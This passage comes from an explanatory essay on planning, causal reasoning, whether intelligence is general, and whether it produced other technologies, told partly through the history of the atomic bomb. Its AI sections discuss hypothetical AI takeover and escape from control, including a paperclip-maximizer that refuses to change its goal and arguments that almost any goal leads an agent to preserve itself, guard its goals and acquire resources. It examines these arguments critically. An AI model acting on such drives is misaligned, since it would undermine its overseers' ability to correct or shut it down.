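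Ashby breaks the method into three operations: translating the problem into the model, searching the model, and translating the answer back. The method is worth using only if the three together take less time than searching the real thing. Le Verrier's translation required years of observations of Uranus and a theory of gravity, but other people had already done most of that work.

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works in this way. If an animal carries in its head a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions, he wrote, it can try out alternatives, choose the best and prepare for future situations. The model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers whose parts move in the same rhythm as the tides.

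The philosopher Daniel Dennett later classified creatures by how they test their actions. A Darwinian creature's genes determine its behaviour, and it dies if that behaviour is bad. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries various actions and repeats the ones that bring rewards, so it can learn from any mistake that doesn't kill it. A Popperian creature first tries actions in an inner model and discards the worst. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, and Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* quotes him as saying that simulating actions allows "our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett's last type, the Gregorian creature, also uses tools and ideas that other people have made. For example, a sailor with a chart can steer around rocks she has never seen.

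Rats may be Popperian to a limited extent. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus normally fire according to where the rat is. When the rat pauses at a fork in a maze, these cells fire in sequences that represent locations ahead along the possible paths. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that these sequences closely match the path the rat then takes. According to several theories, the rat is simulating its options, but the recordings alone can't establish that.

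### Why the model has to be causal

A model can predict well and still be useless for planning. Somebody who knows that cocks crow at sunrise can use the crowing to predict the light, but waking the cock at midnight won't bring the sun up. Mariel Goddu's *Suffused with causality*, an essay on how people come to understand cause and effect, uses this example to introduce interventionism, the view that one thing causes another if changing the first, while keeping everything else the same, would change the second. Sunrise causes the crowing in this sense, because changing when the sun rises would change when the cock crows.

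The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the mathematics of this difference, which he calls the difference between seeing and doing. Suppose a timber company records the crew size at each log jam and the number of days until the jam clears. Half the jams are bad and half are mild. A large crew shortens a bad jam from 10 days to 6, and a mild one from 2 days to 1. But the foremen send large crews to nine in ten of the bad jams and one in ten of the mild ones, so in the company's records, jams with large crews last 5.5 days on average and jams with small crews last 2.8.

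A manager who has only these averages can make good predictions. If she hears that a large crew has gone out, she is right to expect a long jam. But if she concludes that large crews make jams last longer and sends small crews everywhere, the average jam will lengthen from just over 4 days to 6. Sending large crews everywhere would have shortened it to 3.5. She can infer from a large crew that the jam is probably bad, because the foremen send large crews to bad jams. Once she sets the crew size herself, she can no longer infer anything about the jam from it.

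In Pearl's method, the planner writes one equation for each thing in the model, showing what determines it. To find out what an action would do, she deletes the equation for the thing she would set, puts in her chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. Here she would delete the foremen's rule for choosing crews and keep the facts about how fast crews clear jams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out that an intervention in this sense need not involve a person. An outbreak of flu that shrank crews at random, without affecting the jams in any other way, would also count.

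Planners can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a real cause as a mere correlation. The New Atlantis' *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion* recounts how the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that the link between smoking and lung cancer might not be causal, pointing to a correlation between apple imports and the divorce rate that clearly wasn't. Smoking does cause lung cancer, so a smoker who followed Fisher's doubts would have passed up quitting, a very good plan for avoiding the disease.

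Children learn to predict events before they fully see that they can bring them about. Goddu describes a study in which two-, three- and four-year-olds watched a toy car roll up to a wall, after which a pinwheel some distance away began to spin. Children of all three ages soon looked towards the pinwheel when the car approached. When the experimenters asked them to make the pinwheel spin, all the age groups copied the action if they had seen a person push the car. If the car had moved by itself, only the four-year-olds reliably picked it up and touched it to the wall.

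A planner needs a causal model only of the parts of the world that its actions will change. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, can rely on any sign that predicts rain, even one that doesn't cause it, because carrying the umbrella won't affect the weather.

### How people plan with limited effort

Even with good subgoals, people can't examine every possibility. At 0.8 seconds for each imagined state, imagining all of the 30,000 four-step sequences would take a person more than a day. Kuperwajs and colleagues review experiments on how people plan while considering far fewer sequences.

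In one experiment, participants moved through a network where each move brought a gain or a loss, and the best routes went through a large loss to reach larger gains. People looked ahead along several branches, dropped those that seemed unpromising, and divided the task into smaller ones. Dropping branches saves much effort, but in this game anyone who dropped every branch at its first large loss would have missed the best routes.

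In another experiment, discs of different sizes scrolled down a touchscreen, and participants under time pressure traced a path through them with a finger, earning more for larger discs. Their paths were consistent with planning several steps ahead. When they had to simplify their planning, they tended to look less far ahead or update their plans less often, rather than judge the discs less carefully.

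People can stop looking ahead once they reach a familiar situation. According to one theory, called plan-until-habit, they search a few steps and then rely on a remembered sense of how good the resulting situation is. A driver in an unfamiliar neighbourhood may work out how to reach the main road and leave the rest to habit. People also seem to simplify the problem itself, keeping only the details that affect the choice. Each shortcut saves effort but risks a mistake, and several of the theories treat how much to think as a separate problem. More planning is worthwhile only if it might change what the person does and the improvement would justify the time.

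Chess players seem to follow this principle to some extent. Researchers took positions from 12.5 million online games and used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain from a deep search over a shallow one. Players spent longer on positions where deep search helped more, and this pattern was more pronounced among stronger players. The finding fits the theory, but it doesn't show how players used the extra time.

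Researchers have studied planning more closely in a simpler game, 4-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions. A computer model predicts people's moves by scoring each position on its partly completed rows, following the most promising line of play and pruning poor ones. It also sometimes leaves out a feature of the board, as a player might overlook it. When researchers fitted the model to individual players, they found that experts planned further ahead than novices and overlooked less.

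In chess it is less clear how much of expertise is planning. In 1946 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference between the searches of stronger and weaker players. The stronger players were better at memorising and reconstructing positions. Chase and Simon found in 1973 that players remembered legal positions better than scrambled ones, and proposed that they remember a board as a set of familiar patterns. But later experiments found that time pressure, or having to count backwards while playing, hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts do rely on search. Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that there is still no step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess. If good players choose moves largely by recognising patterns, their moves depend partly on searches that they or their teachers did years earlier.

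### Long and unlikely paths

An explosion is a causal path with an enormous number of links, but once the fuse is burning, nobody has to choose anything, because the most likely thing happens at every link. A parcel traveling from Kyoto to Minneapolis, by contrast, follows an intricate path. Each event is ordinary, such as a clerk reading a label or a plane taking off, but at each stage the parcel could easily have gone somewhere else. If 12 handlers in a row each sent it to one of ten places at random, only one parcel in a trillion would follow the right route, so doing so requires about 40 bits of steering.

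An unlikely result doesn't prove that anybody planned it. Evolution produces intricate things without foresight, and Simon offered an explanation in a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and both have to stop when the telephone rings. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds groups of ten parts that hold together by themselves, then joins ten groups into a larger one and ten of those into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the group he is working on.

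If the telephone rings once for every hundred parts added, Tempus finishes an average of 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora completes nine out of ten of his groups. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. An exact calculation gives a figure closer to 2,000, because Simon's shortcut undercounts the time Hora spends on groups that nobody interrupts. An unlikely whole becomes quite likely if its parts can survive on their own. Simon argued that complex organisms could evolve this way, and that recognisable progress plays the same role in problem solving. He concluded that even the most insightful problem solving needs only trial and error guided by signs of progress.

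*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives more weight to foresight. Evolution can't build a complex organ unless each stage is immediately useful, or useful for some other reason. Yudkowsky imagines an eye that needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene were present in a fifth of the population, independently of the others, only one individual in 3,125 would have all five, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the complete eye. A designer can make all five parts together. The St. Croix dam was likewise of no use to the loggers until it was finished.

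Simon and Yudkowsky agree on much about planning, since both describe a search that happens before acting. In evolution, each intermediate step has to survive in the world, whereas a planner's steps need to work only in a model until the whole plan is ready. Planning can therefore find paths that evolution would almost never follow, such as those that begin with a long series of disadvantageous steps.

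A plan can also fail during execution. If each of 100 steps works 99 per cent of the time, and the plan fails if any step fails, its chance of success is 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. But a plan of 1,000 steps with that reliability has only a 37 per cent chance of success. For a 90 per cent chance, no more than about one step in 9,500 could fail. People rarely do anything that reliably, so it is surprising that long plans ever succeed.

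Long plans succeed largely because people check their work. If each step of a 100-step plan has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the plan succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. Now suppose people notice every failure at once and can retry the step once. The chance that a step fails both times is 1 in 10,000, and the plan succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they miss one failure in ten, the figure falls to about 90 per cent, so the quality of the checks can matter as much as how well people carry out the steps.

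Checking less often can also be enough. Someone who tests the result after every ten steps, and repeats those ten if anything has gone wrong, needs about 111 steps on average to complete a 100-step plan. Testing only at the end, and starting again after each failure, would take about 273. For a 1,000-step plan at the same reliability, the figures are about 1,100 and 23 million. The gap grows so fast for the same reason that Hora's did.

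Repeating a step works only if the failure was bad luck and did no lasting harm. If the planner's model is wrong, the same step may fail every time. She then has to correct the model and replan from wherever she has ended up, as a driver who misses a turn looks for a new route. Replanning also leaves her fewer possibilities to search, because she can plan a few steps, see how they turn out and then plan a few more. In chaotic systems such as the weather, she may have to plan this way because small errors grow quickly.

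Some actions leave no time for correction. Scientific American compares raising a cup with throwing. If the cup is lighter than expected, the drinker can slow her hand before it hits her nose. But a movement that lasts less than an eighth of a second is over before she can react, so her brain has to plan every detail in advance. When the distance to a target doubles, the time window for releasing an accurate throw becomes eight times shorter, and by one estimate a reliable throw would then need 64 times as many neurons. A crew that uses dynamite to clear a log jam also has to find its mistakes in advance, because it can't correct them after the charge explodes.

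## Is intelligence general, and does it bring its own purpose?

Dynamite only explodes, whatever people use it for. Many writers on AI hold that intelligence has no such fixed effect. They claim that intelligence is general, meaning that one ability can find good actions in almost any kind of situation, and that it has no purpose of its own, meaning that it can serve almost any aim. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a program that could play chess equally well to win or to lose would have no purpose of its own, but it would not be general, because it could only play chess.

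### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. In *Universal Intelligence*, they describe an agent that repeatedly sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment keeps tossing two coins, and the agent earns a reward whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The rewards define the goal, so a new goal requires a new environment.

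The agent's score is:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E*

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the score. π is the agent, a rule that gives the next action based on everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never total more than 1, and μ is any one of these. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which Legg and Hutter define as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on an agreed computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while an irregular string of the same length almost always needs a program about as long as itself.

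Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58, but 58 is marked wrong on intelligence tests.

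Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure. It plays chess superbly, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue scores little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The weights are also a problem. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), they make the score depend almost entirely on the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

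The choice of reference machine matters too. Changing the machine alters each environment's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about a million trillion trillion. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, exploited this by choosing a machine that gives great weight to an environment where any agent that departs from one prescribed course of behaviour never receives another reward. AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score near the bottom on another, and any behaviour that a program can describe can score near the top on some machine. They conclude that the score, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". The formula gives "general" an exact meaning, but it can't rank two real agents until somebody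 justifies the choice of machine.

### No free lunch

Decades ago Ashby wrote on an index card, "Is there a general intelligence? A universal weapon is as likely." On another card he noted that every piece of wisdom becomes the worst folly in the opposite environment, and mathematicians later proved something close to this.

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods of solving problems do equally well on average. Wolpert, who began publishing these results in the 1990s, reviews them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Suppose a river either jams or stays clear on each of three days, and all eight possible histories are equally likely. If a forecaster has seen jams on the first two days, two histories remain, one with a jam on the third day and one without, so she has an even chance of being right whatever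 rule she uses. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) works through a similar case with eight equally likely situations, in which every learning method has an expected error of exactly one half.

The same holds for search. Wolpert points out that, averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that walks downhill is no better at finding the lowest point than one that walks uphill. In most of these landscapes, the height at each point has no connection with the height next to it, so a downward step doesn't help locate the bottom.

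Wolpert imagines two scientists who test the same set of theories on fresh data. One keeps the theory that predicted best, and the other keeps the one that predicted worst. Under these assumptions, their theories predict the next experiment equally well on average across all possible worlds.

### How much the world's regularity helps

Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. Wolpert considers this kind of reply incomplete. A method's performance depends on how closely it matches the problems it is used on, and knowing that some problems are more common than others isn't enough to tell which method matches them. Weighting by simplicity is itself an assumption about the world. Averaged over every possible way of weighting the problems, all methods again perform equally well.

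The theorem holds only under special conditions, though. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact conditions for a set of equally likely problems. All search methods perform equally well across the set only if shuffling any problem's payoffs among its options always produces another problem in the set. A set of maps of real riverbeds fails this test, because shuffling the depths on a map produces a riverbed that no river could carve. Igel and Toussaint report that a negligible share of all possible sets pass, and that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

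*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) goes further and calls the assumption behind the theorems absurd for any real situation, because the world is "massively structured". Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for that structure in data. They found that real datasets compress well, whereas nearly all randomly generated ones are impossible to compress. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had no spatial pattern for the networks to use, the networks fitted the correct answers more readily than random answers, and the researchers could prove that much of what the networks learned would carry over to new cases. They attribute this to a bias towards simplicity that the networks and the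 data share.

This is good evidence that one method can learn about many unrelated subjects. But the evidence comes from datasets people chose to collect, and people tend to collect data where they expect a pattern. Past regularity also cannot prove that the world will stay regular because, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, the proof would have to assume that the future resembles the past.

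Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely. They observe that simplicity and complexity coexist, as when particles combine into molecules and galaxies. This is a stronger objection to the particular weights Legg and Hutter give to environments than to general learning. A galaxy is intricate, but it follows laws that fit on a page, and a learner can use those laws without assuming that everything is simple.

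Human intelligence is the usual example of general intelligence, but some researchers think people overestimate how general it is. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are good at what evolution required of them and don't notice what they're bad at. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that easily beats him. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have answered that the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people's time, memory and attention are limited, so they can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems.

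That fraction is weak evidence of a human limitation, because no mind could do better. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on ten yes-or-no facts has to cover 1,024 cases, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such rules, a number with more than 300 digits. Almost all of them have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise it case by case. Chess is a stronger example because it is full of patterns and people are still much worse at it than machines.

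Ashby was right that no weapon could defeat every conceivable enemy, but one that worked against most of the enemies people actually meet would still be remarkable. Similarly, the regularity of the world makes possible an intelligence that can handle most of the problems it actually meets, though it doesn't guarantee that the same mind will be equally good at everything.

### Good predictors agree and good steerers need not

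Muscular strength is also useful for many tasks, but it contributes the same thing to each, a push or a pull. Intelligence contributes whichever action suits the aim, so its effects vary as widely as aims do. Equal explosive charges produce equal blasts, whichever crew sets them off. By contrast, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war, who work towards opposite results.

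Yudkowsky and Soares use the generals to contrast steering with prediction. Suppose several AI systems learn to predict the next picture from a webcam that points at the sky. Whatever their design, the good ones will predict blue, grey or black, not plaid. If they start with the same information, their predictions converge because they are all tested against the same reality. Skill at steering doesn't produce the same convergence, since a skilled driver can head for any town on the map.

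Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Events can show that the probabilities were wrong but not that the utility function was, so Yudkowsky and Soares call the utility function a free parameter. More data and computing power will therefore tend to correct an AI system's mistaken predictions, but they won't automatically correct an aim that its makers didn't want.

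The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The word "almost" excludes paradoxical cases, such as a highly intelligent agent whose goal is to be stupid. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate the thesis with chess computers, which vary greatly in strength but all have the same goal.

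Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, but people easily mistake it for a claim about what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk slide from the first claim to the second and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. People of almost any height can work in almost any occupation, yet most jockeys are short. Similarly, even if every combination of intelligence and aim is possible, how engineers build and train AI systems could make some combinations common and others very rare.

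### Müller and Cannon's objection

Bostrom's thesis is one of two premises in a standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. The other is that AI may become superintelligent, meaning far better than people in almost every domain, and escape human control. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In Bostrom's thesis it is instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given end. The premise about losing control seems to require general intelligence, an ability like the human one but greater. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

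Müller and Cannon don't think using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would make the argument work. Instrumental programs such as AlphaGo already play Go better than any person, but they have no information about anything beyond the board, so it is hard to see how they could threaten humanity. A general intelligence could consider the wider world, but then it could presumably also consider its own goals, as people often do. Somebody raised to spend her life counting grains of sand might reflect on this and stop, and Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a mind superior to hers from doing the same. They still think badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

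Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but asks what standard it would use to judge them. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If somebody suggests that it preserve ecosystems instead, its only criterion for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping its present goal will usually produce more, so the AI doesn't switch.

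Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker then changes its goal, but for the sake of paperclips. Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental, including the capacity for ethical reasoning. On that view, both premises of the argument can use the same meaning of "intelligence".

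His reply is weaker if moral realism is true, meaning that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. A sufficiently intelligent mind might then discover these moral facts. We would also have to assume that it would be motivated by them, since a person can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Häggström leaves the question open but thinks the argument about risk still holds.

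Häggström's answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors raises another difficulty. Lindenfors asked why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström said that an AI which changed its mind in this way would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This protects the thesis by definition, but it also allows an AI to have the goal of looking for better goals. Müller and Cannon are then right that an intelligent mind can revise its goals, and Häggström is right that it needn't. Whether it does depends on how the particular mind works. Humans are an uncertain guide because, as Häggström notes, it is debatable whether they have final goals at all.

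### Are resources useful for every aim?

Even if intelligence brings no aim of its own, it might still lead an agent towards certain means. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro have argued that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to stay in existence, improve itself, keep its goals unchanged and acquire resources. Hospitals and armies, for example, have very different goals, but both need money and electricity. The claim matters to the argument about risk because an agent with a harmless-sounding goal might take resources that people need.

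A resource can be useful but not worth the trouble of getting. Acquiring it takes time and may start a conflict, and some goals require few resources. For example, a log driver who has one small jam to clear needs a pole and has no reason to seize steamboats.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the claim using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked whether a perfectly rational agent with randomly selected desires would still favour some kinds of choice. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. As an example of the last tendency, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another to a room where the agent can pick any of three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will choose the door to the room three times out of four.

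Gallow found no similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Random desires can concern anything, including how events unfold, so an agent might as easily dislike owning things as like it. He concluded that the biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably bring catastrophe.

Real aims aren't random, which limits how far Gallow's result applies to actual AI systems. People usually ask for a particular outcome and care less about how it is achieved, and money or energy helps with many such requests. Gallow's agent also favours keeping its options open, which resources tend to help with. But these points depend on the agent's aims and situation. Intelligence alone doesn't show that an agent will gather resources, let alone how many.

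### Intelligence as a service

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether advanced AI needs lasting aims. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he treats intelligence as a resource that people can use for one task at a time. One system might translate a document, another might design a bridge, and a third might check the design. Each would use limited resources and stop once it had delivered its result. Drexler argues that a large enough collection of such services could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, including develop better AI.

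Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a system built only to predict would have to steer, because good predictions about the physical world often require experiments. For example, a researcher who finds halfway through building her apparatus that she needs stronger magnets has to change her plan. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build a very powerful AI that only predicts. It has less force against Drexler, who accepts that a service will pursue an aim during a task and denies only that the aim must continue afterward.

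Tasks with no natural end are a harder problem for his proposal. The companies that built the St. Croix dam, for example, wanted the river kept free of jams every season. They could have bought that as a series of short jobs, with somebody approving each release of water, or put one system in charge of the river indefinitely. The system in charge would then have a standing aim because its customers had one.

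## Did intelligence produce the other technologies?

People had to develop dynamite, just as they had to develop the guns in Yudkowsky's reply. If they developed explosives, engines and chemistry by thinking, then intelligence is the source of these other kinds of power as well as a rival to them. But people can also discover a technology by accident, or copy one and improve it slightly without knowing why it works.

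### Weak fingers and powerful tools

In MIRI's essay on the power of intelligence, Yudkowsky describes life five million years ago, when predators had teeth, claws and muscle and their prey had shells, horns and venom. Whenever one species evolved a thicker shell, another evolved a way to crack it, and none gained a lasting advantage everywhere. The ancestors of humans did not seem likely to win this contest. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree, and their bodies couldn't produce nearly enough heat to melt metal. Manipulating DNA would have seemed impossible, because a finger is far too big to pick up part of a molecule. Their descendants now cut down trees, melt metal and manipulate DNA, using tools that they made with other tools.

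Yudkowsky credits the brain with producing the other technologies, and money too. He complains that people ask where an AI would get money as if the first humans had simply found it. He argues that humans imagined money into existence and that it works only because they still believe in it. A bee, for example, won't accept an electronic payment for its honey.

The comparison with other animals is good evidence that something in human heads made the difference. But people also use their heads to copy, remember, talk and cooperate, and Yudkowsky counts much of this as intelligence. He also includes charisma, since it too comes from the brain. On this broad definition, intelligence is almost certainly the main source of human technology, because people have few other advantages. The claim is less certain if intelligence means only the ability to work out which actions will bring about an aim.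 People can also get technology by copying, as when someone makes a good bow by copying her neighbour's exactly and works out very little herself.

### The last invention

If reasoning does produce technology, a machine that reasoned better than people could take over the work of inventing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

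His conclusion depends on how much of inventing is design. If inventors spend most of their time waiting for experiments, materials or money, a better designer will finish the design sooner but still have to wait for the rest.

Economists have a more modest version of the idea. In 1957 Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing, because it let breeders produce corn suited to each locality. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) suggest that AI could become such a method for research in general. They distinguish this from automation. An assembly-line robot makes an existing product more cheaply, whereas a program that predicts which molecules are worth testing changes how a company looks for new products.

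Cockburn and colleagues found strong evidence that research on learning systems had shifted towards applications since 2009. This measures what researchers were working on, but not whether they were inventing more. The economists also expected companies to race for control of large datasets, which suggests they didn't think reasoning was the only scarce ingredient. And a method of inventing needn't involve much reasoning. Corn breeders, for example, crossed many lines of plants and kept the crosses that grew well.

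### From fission to a bomb

The atomic bomb is a good test of how much reasoning contributes, because physicists worked out that it might be possible years before anyone could build one. But the first step was a baffling experimental result. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium among the products. They had expected something much closer to uranium's weight, but barium is little more than half as heavy.

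Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled to Sweden. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a uranium nucleus could split in two, like a stretched drop of liquid. They calculated that each split would release about 200 million electronvolts, roughly 20 million times as much energy as a molecule of TNT releases. Frisch confirmed the splitting in an experiment in January and named it fission.

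The idea of a chain reaction came from reasoning. In 1933 Leo Szilard realised that if one neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of these could break up another nucleus. He didn't know which element would do this. Nobody could deduce how many neutrons uranium released either, so groups in Paris and New York measured it in early 1939 and found about two or more per fission.

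If each fission causes two more, the number of fissions doubles at each step. A kilogram of uranium-235, the form the bomb needed, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. About 81 doublings would split nearly all of them, and at a hundred-millionth of a second per doubling, this would take less than a millionth of a second. A real bomb blows itself apart before the reaction gets that far.

Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235, the smallest amount that would sustain a chain reaction. They got about 600 grams, but the true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. They had no measurement of how readily fast neutrons split the nucleus, and the value they assumed was several times too high. Their mistake made a bomb seem much easier to build than it was, and their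 paper helped persuade the British government to look into building one.

Most of the remaining work was industrial. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $2 billion at 1940s prices. More than four-fifths of this went to the two sites that produced the nuclear material. Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, an artificial element that can also sustain a chain reaction. Copper was so scarce during the war that engineers at Oak Ridge borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury for their magnet coils. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent of the money. These shares don't show how much design mattered, because nobody would have paid for the factories without the calculations.

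The designers also had to change their plans when measurements surprised them. They first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they found that some atoms in plutonium from a reactor split spontaneously so often that the pieces would blow apart before they had fully met. They switched to squeezing a ball of plutonium with conventional explosives, which had to push inward from every side at once. They weren't confident enough in this design to use it untried, so they tested a complete bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. The uranium bomb used the simpler gun method, and an American crew dropped it on Hiroshima three weeks later without a full test beforehand.

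### What nature already contains

The physicists could only find energy that uranium already held, however well they reasoned. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes dangerous capabilities as "latent in nature" and says a deep enough understanding will uncover them. He argues that people can't limit such understanding to good uses. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) gives the example of quantum mechanics, which helped lead to semiconductors, much of modern medicine and nuclear weapons. He sees the problem as increased capability, whether in humans or machines.

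Intelligence can find powerful technologies only where nature allows them, which limits the argument that it is their source. If uranium had released fewer than one neutron per fission, the same physicists, reasoning just as well, might still have discovered fission but could not have used it to build a bomb. Even an expert can be badly wrong about what nature allows, as Admiral William Leahy was when he told President Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

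The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would stay inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Nielsen compares this error with a 1946 calculation in which physicists correctly concluded that a hydrogen bomb wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. He is glad that the mistake was about the lithium and not the atmosphere.

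Knowing how to build a bomb is also not enough to build one. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs. According to Nielsen, such people still can't build a bomb because they lack fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that the wartime factories produced at such expense.

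People can also find a latent power without understanding it. Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder while looking for drugs that would prolong life, and the Chinese word for it means "fire medicine". A Taoist text from around the ninth century warns that some people who heated a mixture containing sulphur and saltpetre had burned their hands and faces and burned down the house. Chemists didn't identify oxygen until the 1770s, so for centuries gunpowder makers improved their mixtures without knowing that saltpetre supplied the fire with oxygen.

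### Starving where others lived well

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people used reasoning to invent new technologies long before modern science. Like Yudkowsky, he starts with the contest between predators and prey. Plants and animals take many generations to evolve a new defence, but a person who understands cause and effect can devise a trap or remove a poison within a lifetime. In Pinker's view, tools "arise by mental design", and their makers test and adjust them.

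One of Pinker's examples is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. They fan smoke into it, seal the other exits where smoke comes out, and put their ears to the ground to hear where the animal is. On one hunt, they dug several holes without success. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot and marked the spot. They dug there and found the armadillo at once. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of their methods and improvised others.

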